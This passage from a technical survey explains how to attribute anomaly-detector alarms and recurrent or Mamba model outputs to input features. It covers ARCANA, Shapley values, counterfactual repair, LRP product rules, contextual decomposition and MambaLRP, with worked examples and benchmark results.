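The faulty sensor still has the largest error in this example, but that is not guaranteed. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an artificial dataset in which one feature of the normal data is the sum of two others, $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$. An autoencoder can therefore copy $x_2$ and $x_5$ and rebuild $x_1$ as $x_5 - x_2$. If $x_5$ is corrupted from 0.59 to 0.80 in a record with $x_1 = 0.35$ and $x_2 = 0.24$, this autoencoder copies the corrupted value without error and rebuilds $x_1$ as 0.56, so the whole error falls on a healthy feature. Another autoencoder that rebuilds $x_5$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$ would put the whole error on $x_5$, although both rebuild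 normal data perfectly.

### ARCANA: the smallest correction

Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, introduced a method called ARCANA that doesn't divide up the error at all. It looks for a small correction $b$ that would make the input normal, by minimizing

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac12\lVert x+b-AE(x+b)\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert b\rVert_1$$

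The first term is small when the autoencoder can rebuild the corrected input $x+b$. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the corrections, a penalty that tends to make most of them exactly zero. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between the two terms. The autoencoder's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts $b$. To get a feature's importance, Roelofs and colleagues average the size of its correction over the alarm period and divide by the total for all features.

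In the example, suppose ARCANA lowers the first reading by $t$ and leaves the others alone. The remaining squared error is $\tfrac23(3-t)^2$, so the quantity to minimize is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{3}(3-t)^2 + \alpha t$$

and its minimum lies where $3 - t = \dfrac{3\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 0.17, which gives $b \approx (-2.83, 0, 0)$. All the blame now falls on the faulty sensor. Raising both healthy readings to 3 would also make the input normal, but it would cost twice as much in the penalty.

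With $\alpha = 0.8$, the right-hand side is 6, which is more than the whole deviation of 3, so the best correction is zero. A single reading would have to deviate by more than 6 for the minimum to include any correction.

Roelofs and colleagues nevertheless used $\alpha = 0.8$ and got useful corrections. Their network and faults differ from those in the example, but how the search runs may also matter. The documentation page *energy_fault_detector.root_cause_analysis.arcana*, for an open-source package that includes ARCANA, lists defaults of $\alpha = 0.8$, a start from the reconstruction, and 400 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. The 2021 paper uses the Adam optimiser, which typically moves each entry by about the learning rate per step, or about 0.4 in 400 steps. In the example, $b$ would start at $(-2, 1, 1)$ and stop near $(-1.6, 0.6, 0.6)$, with 43 per cent of the correction still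 on the healthy sensors. After about 1,000 steps it would be close to $(-1, 0, 0)$, and further steps would shrink it to zero. A user should therefore check whether the ranking changes with the number of steps as well as with $\alpha$.

The main test used public data from a wind turbine with 55 measurements, such as temperatures, wind speed and blade angles. Roelofs and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a year of normal operation and then added a steadily growing error to one week of wind-speed readings. Relative to each sensor's standard deviation, the reconstruction error was largest for wind speed, but only slightly larger than for a generator bearing temperature. ARCANA gave wind speed an importance of over 80 per cent and every other measurement less than 10 per cent.

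They also describe two real alarms from offshore turbines with about 250 sensors each. In the first, a wind-speed sensor had broken. Both methods ranked it first, and ARCANA gave it 45 per cent of the importance, followed by relative wind direction at 15 per cent. The scaled errors were hard to read because some sensors had hardly varied during the alarm, and dividing by a standard deviation close to zero made their errors very large. In the second, technicians had refitted part of a power converter, which changed the conductivity of its cooling water. ARCANA ranked water conductivity first, with only about 12 per cent of the importance, while the reconstruction errors pointed to the voltage of a power pack.

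One planted fault and two selected cases don't show how often ARCANA finds the cause, and Roelofs and colleagues didn't compare it with other explanation methods. The planted fault suits ARCANA's main assumption, that a fault affects only a few measurements. If two of the three temperature sensors had failed together and the input were $(3, 3, 0)$, ARCANA with $\alpha = 0.1$ would correct the third reading, which is the healthy one. The target scalar that ARCANA reduces is the plain squared error, but the turbine detector raises an alarm based on the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between the errors.

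ARCANA is now part of a larger benchmark. Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, collected data from 93 substations that supply buildings with heat. Their autoencoders detected 60 per cent of the faults before a customer reported a problem, with an average lead of 3.9 days. These figures measure detection, not the search for root causes, which the paper illustrates with three use cases.

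### Shapley values and the choice of normal

Shapley values can divide the total error among the inputs that caused it. They need a baseline to replace features treated as absent. In the sensor example, any three equal readings seem to qualify, since the autoencoder reconstructs them without error.

| Explanation of the total error of 6 | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
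| Squared error of each feature | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, baseline (3, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 6, so completeness doesn't help choose between them. The baseline (1, 1, 1) is the autoencoder's own reconstruction, and it gives the same result as the squared errors. With (3, 3, 3) as the baseline, the whole error is attributed to the two healthy readings and none to the faulty one. The right baseline is what the sensors would have read without the fault, but that is what the user is trying to find out. ARCANA can be seen as a search for that baseline.

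*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) handles absent features with a probabilistic version of principal component analysis (PCA), a linear compression method. This version treats the data as draws from a probability distribution, so the value of each group of known features can be calculated exactly. For time series, *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) searches for neighbouring data in the latent space of a variational autoencoder or in another compressed representation of the data.

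Antwarg and colleagues used Shapley values to explain the total error and found that the highest-scoring features were mostly those with the largest individual errors. They took this as support for the method. The result also suggests that the extra computation seldom changed the ranking, as with the baseline (1, 1, 1).

Their main method has a different target scalar, the reconstructed value of one feature at a time. It works in three steps:

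1. Rank the features by reconstruction error and keep the top ones, enough to cover a set share of the total (80 per cent in their work with a car manufacturer).
2. For each of these, compute Shapley values for its reconstructed value, with the other features as inputs. They use Kernel SHAP, an approximation that fills in absent features from a background set of examples.
3. Separate the features that pushed the reconstruction away from the true value from those that pulled it towards the true value.

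They illustrate this with an invented prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The scaled amount is 1, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient's age of 30, his lack of other illnesses and a previous prescription five days earlier all lowered the reconstructed amount, while his recent car accident raised it. A pharmacist can learn more from this than from being told only that the drug amount has a large error. The explanation shows why the autoencoder reconstructed a different amount, so the features it names may themselves be correct. In the sensor example with the baseline (1, 1, 1), it would list the two healthy sensors as the reason for the first sensor's error.

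Antwarg and colleagues took 200 records from the data, without selection, as the background set. To test the method, they corrupted 5,000 records in the artificial dataset, where they knew which features belonged together. The explanations contained the right set of features for all but seven records, and a larger background set fixed those. However, when $x_5$ was corrupted, the right set was $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$ together, so the test could not show whether the method identifies the corrupted feature.

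They also changed the features named in the explanations and measured how far the error fell. For 400 anomalies in credit card data, replacing the features named by the Shapley explanations with their mean values reduced the average error from 0.0252 to 0.0173. The error fell to 0.0181 with random features, so the Shapley explanations had only a small advantage over random choice. It fell to 0.0189 with features from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input. On a dataset of network attacks, replacing the Shapley features with their mean values increased the error from 0.0005 to 0.0006, but replacing them with their reconstructed values reduced it to 0.0003.

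At the car manufacturer, experts used the explanations to review 114 suspicious warranty claims, each with 1,000 features. In over 85 per cent of the claims, the first one to three explanatory features accounted for the anomaly. The four experts interviewed found the explanations helpful, especially for complicated claims. The study had no comparison group that used a plain list of errors instead.

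### Repairing a time series

A counterfactual explanation shows an altered input that the detector would accept as normal. For a machine that records several signals over time, this could be the flagged minute of data with one pressure curve straightened out. An engineer can then see how the signal should have behaved, which a ranking of features can't show.

The usual method starts from the abnormal data and follows the gradient to reduce the anomaly score, with a penalty on the distance from the original. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, object that this often changes every signal a little, which hides the cause. They select the signals whose error stays high for more than 90 per cent of the time window, then set the gradients of the other signals to zero so the search can change only the selected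 ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a water-pump rig with 8 signals and a truck with 11. They measured whether the detector accepts the repaired data, what proportion of the signals changed, and how far the values moved. They report that their method explains anomalies with fewer signals than conventional approaches. That result is likely, though, because the method restricts its search to selected signals, and none of the measures shows whether the changed signals were the faulty ones.

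The sensor example shows why this check matters. Lowering the first reading from 3 to 0 is a valid repair, but so is raising the other two from 0 to 3. Changing only the second reading can't make the input normal, so a failed repair reveals some wrong selections. But the selection relies on each signal's error, which can be large even for healthy signals.

The quality of the detector also matters. The detector flagged 24 per cent of the normal windows in the pump data and none in the truck data, and a repair of a wrongly flagged window explains a false alarm.

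### Anomalies that an autoencoder rebuilds well

All these methods explain an alarm after it is raised, but some anomalies never trigger one. If all three temperature sensors read 100 when normal readings lie between 0 and 1, an autoencoder that reconstructs each reading as the mean of the three also outputs 100, so the reconstruction error is zero.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points that are arbitrarily far from the training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder projects each input onto the same line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent as PCA. A point already on it projects onto itself, so its error is zero. Because the line or plane extends indefinitely, such points exist at any distance from the training data.

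Nonlinearity doesn't necessarily prevent an autoencoder from reconstructing points far from the normal data. Bouman and Heskes consider normal data along the diagonal of a plane and an autoencoder with a single ReLU unit. Training can give the unit a bias that keeps it positive for all normal points, so it behaves like a linear unit there. It stays linear much further out along the diagonal, so the autoencoder reconstructs those points perfectly too. They found similar behaviour in deeper networks on synthetic data, even with a code of a single number, and on real images. An attacker who knew about these regions could use them to avoid detection.

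The same property can lead to a bad repair. In the example with two failed sensors, ARCANA changes $(3, 3, 0)$ to about $(3, 3, 2.83)$, which the autoencoder reconstructs almost perfectly. If normal readings never exceed 1, this "corrected" input is even less normal than the original. Both ARCANA and counterfactual repair accept an input because its reconstruction error is low, so a user should also check that the result resembles real normal data.

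### Detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

An accurate explanation can also reveal that a detector with good test results relies on irrelevant cues. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Kauffmann and colleagues found this effect in anomaly detection as well as in the image codes of CLIP and SimCLR.

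Kauffmann and colleagues used a detector that scores a photograph by its squared pixel distance to the most similar normal photographs, not an autoencoder. For five kinds of manufactured product, including bottles and pills, it found defects with an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 means no missed defects and no false alarms. To explain the score, they inserted a step that converts the picture into waves of different frequencies and back. This doesn't change the score, but it lets layer-wise relevance propagation attribute the score to frequencies as well as pixels. Most of the attribution fell on the defects, but a noticeable part fell on the background, mainly on very fine detail.

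This suggested that the detector would be sensitive to how the software resized the photographs, so they switched to a better resizing method that smooths out such detail. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though image quality had improved. PatchCore, a stronger detector that compares encoded patches of a picture with stored patches from normal ones, also became noticeably worse. An image autoencoder's reconstruction error also adds up squared pixel differences, so it may have the same weakness, but this experiment doesn't test that. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared explanations with annotated defects and found the effect in at least some cases for every detector it covered. Combining several detectors reduced the effect.

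In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) used explanations to remove such cues from PatchCore. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between each patch and its closest normal match. They then used a multimodal language model to label each resulting feature, based on examples, as a real anomaly, a distraction or uncertain. Finally, they switched off the distraction features, amplified the anomaly features and recomputed the scores.

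They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a defective picture gets a higher score than a normal one. Over 40 categories, the average rose from 0.872 to 0.886, while applying the same changes to random features lowered it to 0.855. Most of the gain didn't depend on the language model's labels, since choosing the features from a small set of example pictures reached 0.881. On three further categories, photographed under different conditions, such as new lighting, the version that used the labels raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.660. The method needs some pictures of real defects, which many users of anomaly detection don't have.

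## Passing attribution back through gates and time steps

A recurrent network often has a clear target scalar, such as the score for "positive" after it processes a film review. Attributing that score to the words is difficult because gates multiply signals at every time step. LRP's basic rule covers only sums, so LRP needs another rule for dividing a product's relevance between its two factors. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

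### The LSTM equations

At step $t$ an LSTM receives an item $x_t$, such as the vector of numbers that stands for one word. It also receives two vectors from the previous step, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_{t-1}$, which is its longer-term memory. It then computes

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
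o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are the network's weights. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The vector $z_t$ holds new content, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters memory. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the new hidden state. After the last step, a final layer turns the hidden state into class scores.

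*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) reduces these equations to three operations. The first four lines are weighted sums, each followed by a squashing function. The terms $i_t \odot z_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ are gated products. The fifth line is an accumulation, which shrinks the old memory and adds new content.

Weighted sums are the easy part. For a sum $u = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$ with relevance $R_u$, LRP gives each input a share in proportion to its term:

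$$R_j = \frac{a_j w_j}{u + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u)}\,R_u$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero and absorbs a little relevance. The bias $b$ also absorbs a share, which is not passed further back. A squashing function passes the relevance of its output to its input unchanged.

### Four ways to divide a product

Suppose a gate with value $g$ multiplies a signal with value $s$, and the relevance $R$ of their product $p = gs$ must be divided between them. Gradient times input doesn't solve this problem, because it gives each factor the full value of $p$, which doubles the total. Ancona and colleagues used ordinary gradients for such products when they compared methods on LSTMs. For this reason, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) consider the comparison's LRP results inconclusive in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

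The table shows four rules that do conserve relevance, with their results for a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.6, whose product is −0.3.

| Rule | Share of the gate | Share of the signal | Gate, in the example | Signal, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | $0$ | $R$ | 0 | −0.3 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | 1.5 | −1.8 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | −0.14 | −0.16 |
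| Half each | $\frac12 R$ | $\frac12 R$ | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The proportional rule turns a small negative product into two large scores of opposite sign, because the gate and the signal nearly cancel in the denominator. Arras and colleagues ran into this problem on a sentiment network, where the proportional rule needed a stabilizer of 0.2, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules.

The reasoning behind the first rule is that a gate controls the flow of information and isn't information itself. Arras and colleagues back this up with a mathematical argument. Let $u_g$ and $u_s$ be the weighted sums that feed the gate and the signal, and assume that the relevance of the product is roughly

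$$R(u_g, u_s) = k\,\sigma(u_g)\tanh(u_s)$$

where $k$ is a constant. A first-order Taylor expansion starts from a reference point where $R$ is zero and gives each input its slope times its distance from that point. Since $\sigma$ never reaches zero, $R$ is zero only where $u_s = 0$. The closest such point to the actual inputs is $(u_g, 0)$, with the same gate and no signal. The gate is no distance from this point, so its term vanishes:

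$$R_g \approx 0, \qquad R_s \approx k\,\sigma(u_g)\,u_s$$

The signal's term is somewhat too large because $\tanh$ flattens out. At $u_s = 1$, the term uses 1 instead of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. With a ReLU in place of $\tanh$, the division would be exact. The argument depends on a baseline in which the gate already has its final setting, so whatever set the gate receives no attribution.

### How forgetting shrinks relevance

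The accumulation $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + p_t$ is a sum, so LRP divides its relevance in proportion to the two terms. If the forget gate gets nothing, the share of the old memory passes to $c_{t-1}$, where the same division takes place again. After $k$ steps back, the content $p_{t-k}$ receives

$$R_{t-k} = \Big(\prod_{j=t-k+1}^{t} f_j\Big)\; p_{t-k}\;\frac{R_{c_t}}{c_t}$$

The product of forget gates can become very small. Over 20 steps it is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ if every gate is at 0.9, and $0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$ if every gate is at 0.5. This accurately reflects the stored content, which has shrunk by the same factor. But the formula follows only the direct route through the cell state, and an early word can also affect later content and gates through the hidden state.

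Arras and colleagues suggest changing the network to make it easier to explain. In their versions, the forget gate stays at 1, new content is always positive so that contributions can't cancel each other out, and the remaining gates respond only to the memory cells' outputs, not directly to the input. They expect such networks to solve many of the same problems, though possibly with more memory cells.

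### Who gets credit when a later step erases memory

Suppose a network reads two items. Step 1 stores the value 2. Step 2 halves the memory and adds 1, so the output is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. LRP with the first product rule assigns each step a relevance of 1.

Now suppose that removing step 2 leaves the forget gate fully open. The output is still 2, so occlusion gives step 2 a score of zero. (If the gate stayed at one half, the output would fall to 1 and occlusion would match LRP.) Shapley values average what each step adds over both orders of adding them. Step 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, while step 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second.

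| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

All three rows are correct. LRP measures how much each step contributed to the final memory, with the gates fixed at the values they took. Occlusion measures how the output would change if one step had not happened, including any change in the gates. Shapley values measure a step's effect, averaged over cases with and without the other step. An engineer needs LRP to find out what the memory contains and occlusion to find out whether a reading mattered. Under occlusion, two readings that can substitute for each other can both score zero.

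### Contextual decomposition

Neither LRP nor occlusion has a separate place for the effect of step 2 on the content from step 1. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced a method that does. Contextual decomposition takes a chosen phrase and splits every hidden state and cell state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The part $\beta$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma$ comes from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words. The final layer's weights then convert $\beta_T$ into a score for the phrase.

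To keep the parts separate, the method first has to divide each gate among the things that feed it: the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state, and the bias. A gate is a nonlinear function of their sum, so there is no unique division. Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one after another, record how much the gate changes each time, and average over the possible orders, much as Shapley values do. For two inputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a $\tanh$, the share of $y_1$ is

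$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

There are never more than four inputs, so this takes little computation. Putting the bias first in every order gave better results, because the bias is always present. Each gate is now a sum, so multiplying it by the memory gives a sum of products. A product goes to $\beta$ if its factors come only from the phrase, or from the phrase and a bias. All other products go to $\gamma$.

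In the two-step example, suppose the bias alone would keep the forget gate at 1, so step 2 contributes −0.5 to it. With step 1 as the phrase, the score is $1 \times 2 = 2$, and the loss of $0.5 \times 2$ goes to $\gamma$ as an interaction. With step 2 as the phrase, the score is 1, and with both steps as one phrase, it is 2. The interaction is therefore $2 - 2 - 1 = -1$, the amount that step 2 erased.

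Murdoch and colleagues used this subtraction to study negation in an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They took the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negated. The remainders for positive and negative negations formed two clearly separate groups. The groups overlapped around zero with occlusion, the only other method in their comparison that gives interactions.

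They also measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, in reviews where a long phrase disagreed with the overall verdict. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the gradient method 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Contextual decomposition was also the only method to score "favorite" as positive in the phrase "used to be my favorite".

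These results depend partly on what the score is meant to show. Human annotators judged the phrases without seeing the rest of the review, and contextual decomposition also excludes interactions with the rest of the review from a phrase's score. A method that shows how "favorite" contributed after "used to be" could reasonably give the word a negative score. Arras and colleagues make this objection and apply it to another test, in which Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores with the weights of a linear model that ignores word order.

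The separation of phrase and context is also only approximate, according to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), whose measure of word interactions builds on contextual decomposition. One reason is that Murdoch and colleagues did not decompose the output gate, so it multiplies the phrase's part by a value that also depends on the other words.

The method needs a separate run for every phrase. Scoring each word of a 40-word sentence takes 40 runs of 40 steps, or 1,600 steps, while LRP needs one forward run and one backward run, or 80 steps. Arras and colleagues add that it was unclear in 2019 how to apply the method to recurrent networks other than LSTMs.

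### Removing words and subtracting numbers

Arras and colleagues compared all these methods on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They used 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. For sentences the network had classified correctly, they removed the highest-scoring words for the true class, which should lower accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words, which should raise it.

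The table shows the average change after removing up to three words, scaled so that random removal is 0 and occlusion measured by the change in class probability is 100.

| Method | Highest-scoring words removed | Lowest-scoring words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |
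| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |

Three of the four product rules did little better than chance. The test favours occlusion, because occlusion blanks out words and the test deletes them. LRP that assigns all relevance to the signal nearly matched occlusion on the first measure, although it removes no words and takes far less computation.

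It can also give credit to a word that mainly changes the meaning of another. Across 213 two-word phrases such as "not good", the negation scored 2.5 on average for the negative class, and the positive word scored −1.4. The negation can receive relevance because a word feeds the new content $z_t$ as well as the gates, and relevance reaches "not" through $z_t$.

Nobody knows the right scores for a film review, so Arras and colleagues also designed a task for which the right scores are known. The network reads a list of random numbers, two of which appear in a separate slot that marks them as relevant. It has to output either the sum of the two marked numbers or the first minus the second. In both versions the output is linear in the marked numbers, so the score of each marked number should change linearly with that number, and all other steps should score zero.

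The experiment used 50 LSTMs for each task, each with one memory cell and 17 weights, and each solved its task almost perfectly. On addition, gradient times input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and LRP with the first rule all produced scores that had a correlation of over 99.9 per cent with the numbers. The other three LRP rules failed. Subtraction was harder. A perfect method would score 100, −100 and 100 in this table.

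| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number (%) | Correlation with second number (%) | Attribution on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half each | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
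| LRP, proportional | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

The test lists had 13 or 14 numbers, so spreading attribution evenly over all steps would put about 15 per cent on the two that matter. The proportional and absolute rules did no better.

A network can add two numbers while ignoring their order, but to subtract them it must use its gates to track which came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because every training list had exactly two marked numbers, so the network behaves unpredictably when occlusion removes one. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails when gates are almost fully open or closed, because dividing a gate among its inputs then becomes inaccurate.

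Passing this test doesn't make a method trustworthy on larger networks. Arras and colleagues report that LRP's results, including those from the first rule, got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, though they give no figures. They think the larger networks may have stored the numbers partly in their gates. If so, a rule that assigns no relevance to gates will miss them.

### The Moneybag task

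In the same paper, Arras and colleagues built a task where the decisive event acts only through a gate. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, but coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The reward comes at the end of the game. They trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of states and actions, then used LRP to find which steps contributed to it.

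This LSTM had no forget or output gates, and its input gate depended only on what was already in memory. The network learned to store the moneybag in memory and use it to open the input gate of another cell, which counted coins. When LRP sent all relevance to the signal, the coins received relevance but the moneybag did not. When LRP split relevance between the gate and the signal, either proportionally or equally, the moneybag and the moves towards it also received relevance.

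Suppose the agent picks up three coins after the moneybag, and the network predicts 3. In an idealized version of this network, each coin adds the product of two values, 1 for the gate opened by the moneybag and 1 for the coin signal. Assigning all the attribution to the signal gives each coin 1 and the moneybag 0. Splitting it equally between the gate and the signal gives each coin 0.5 and the moneybag 1.5. The equal split matches the Shapley values, because neither the moneybag nor a coin adds to the prediction without the other.

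The Taylor argument for the first rule doesn't apply here, because this network's signal also comes from a sigmoid and never reaches zero. The evidence is weaker than for the sentiment and arithmetic tasks, since Arras and colleagues show the moneybag result only for individual sequences, without measuring it over many. But it is enough to show that no single rule is best for every gate. The choice depends on whether the gate only lets information through or carries information that the explanation should include.

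### The same products in Mamba

Newer sequence models have similar gates. In a state-space model, the memory changes from step to step only through multiplication and addition. Mamba is a selective version, meaning that it computes the multipliers from the input:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory and $y_t$ is the output at step $t$. The multiplier $\bar A_t$ acts as a forget gate, $\bar B_t$ as an input gate and $C_t$ as an output gate. Mamba then multiplies $y_t$ by one more gate, also computed from the input. Mamba's computation grows linearly with sequence length, while a transformer's, the usual architecture for language models, grows with the square of the length.

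*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) explains Mamba by treating it as a kind of transformer. Transformers compute attention weights, which show how much each position draws on every other. Mamba has no such table, but substituting the first equation into itself produces one:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t\,\bar A_t \bar A_{t-1}\cdots \bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j$$

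The weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ contains the same shrinking product as the LRP formula for the LSTM. The resulting maps look much like those of transformers. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) notes that one layer produces many more maps than a transformer layer because each channel has its own weights. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the approach to two other recurrent language models, RWKV and Griffin. But $\alpha_{t,j}$ describes only the memory part of a layer, and an input close to zero contributes almost nothing even if its weight is large.

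Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapt LRP instead. They start from gradient times input and look for the places where relevance is not conserved. They find three, and repair each by treating part of the computation as a constant during the backward pass:

- **The activation function.** Mamba uses $x\,\sigma(x)$, called SiLU. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as constant.
- **The memory.** MambaLRP treats $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, so all relevance goes to the content and none to the multipliers.
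- **The final gate.** Both factors depend on the input, so gradient times input counts the product twice. If both equal $x = 3$, their product is 9, but the gradient is 6 and gradient times input gives 18. MambaLRP treats half of the product as constant, which brings the total back to 9.

The first two repairs amount to the rule that assigns all the attribution to the signal, and the third assigns half to each factor. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried treating one factor of the final gate as constant, but this worked less well.

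To measure faithfulness, they recorded the class score as they removed parts of the input, once starting with the least relevant part and once with the most relevant. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. Higher scores are better, but scores from different columns aren't comparable.

| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
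| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Hidden attention, combined over layers | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Hidden attention, weighted by gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the three repairs | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

The text columns are for a Mamba language model with 2.8 billion weights, and the last column is for Vision Mamba, which reads a picture as a sequence of patches. The repair to the memory mattered most. Without it, the ImageNet score fell from 4.72 to 0.14, while the score fell to 4.02 without the repair to the final gate and to 4.62 without the repair to SiLU. MambaLRP takes about as long to run as gradient times input.

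Researchers have also used these tools to find out how far back in a text Mamba uses information. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave a small Mamba model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and explained the next tokens it generated. Most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but others were spread throughout the text. In one example, the model completed a sentence with the year 1972, and MambaLRP highlighted earlier dates in the text. *LaTIM* (2025) also traces the influence of one token on another, with a small approximation error that an exact variant removes. Its tests on copying, translation and retrieval suggest that Mamba may fail to recall things from long texts because its focus on relevant tokens is sparse and fades with distance.

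### MambaLIFT: giving the multipliers their share

MambaLRP gives no credit to whatever set the multipliers of the memory, so it could miss an event like the moneybag. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint still awaiting peer review, divide these products instead. Their method explains the difference between the class score of a picture and that of a reference picture. For a product $ab$ whose factors change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ from their reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, the shares are

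$$R_a = b^0\Delta a + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\Delta b + \tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect. In the two-step example, let the reference be an open gate and an empty memory. The gate changes by −0.5 and the stored value by 2, so their joint effect is −1. The stored value therefore gets $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and the gate gets −0.5. Step 2 partly closed the gate and also added 1, so its total is 0.5. This split is again the Shapley result. New content enters the memory through a product of three factors, and each factor gets a third of the effect that occurs only when all three change.

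Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT on VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture in four directions. They chose the settings on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured faithfulness on 1,000 others. When they replaced pixels with the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller version of VMamba, compared with 3.88 for their own adaptation of MambaLRP and 2.54 for integrated gradients with the same references. On the larger version, its lead over MambaLRP was smaller, at 3.81 to 3.72. When they blurred the pixels instead, MambaLIFT was not clearly better than MambaLRP on either version.

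MambaLIFT's small gain takes a lot of computation. On the smaller version, MambaLRP took 0.06 seconds per picture, while MambaLIFT took 8.7 seconds, or 3.2 seconds with its four references processed together. Part of the gap arises because MambaLIFT uses higher numerical precision.

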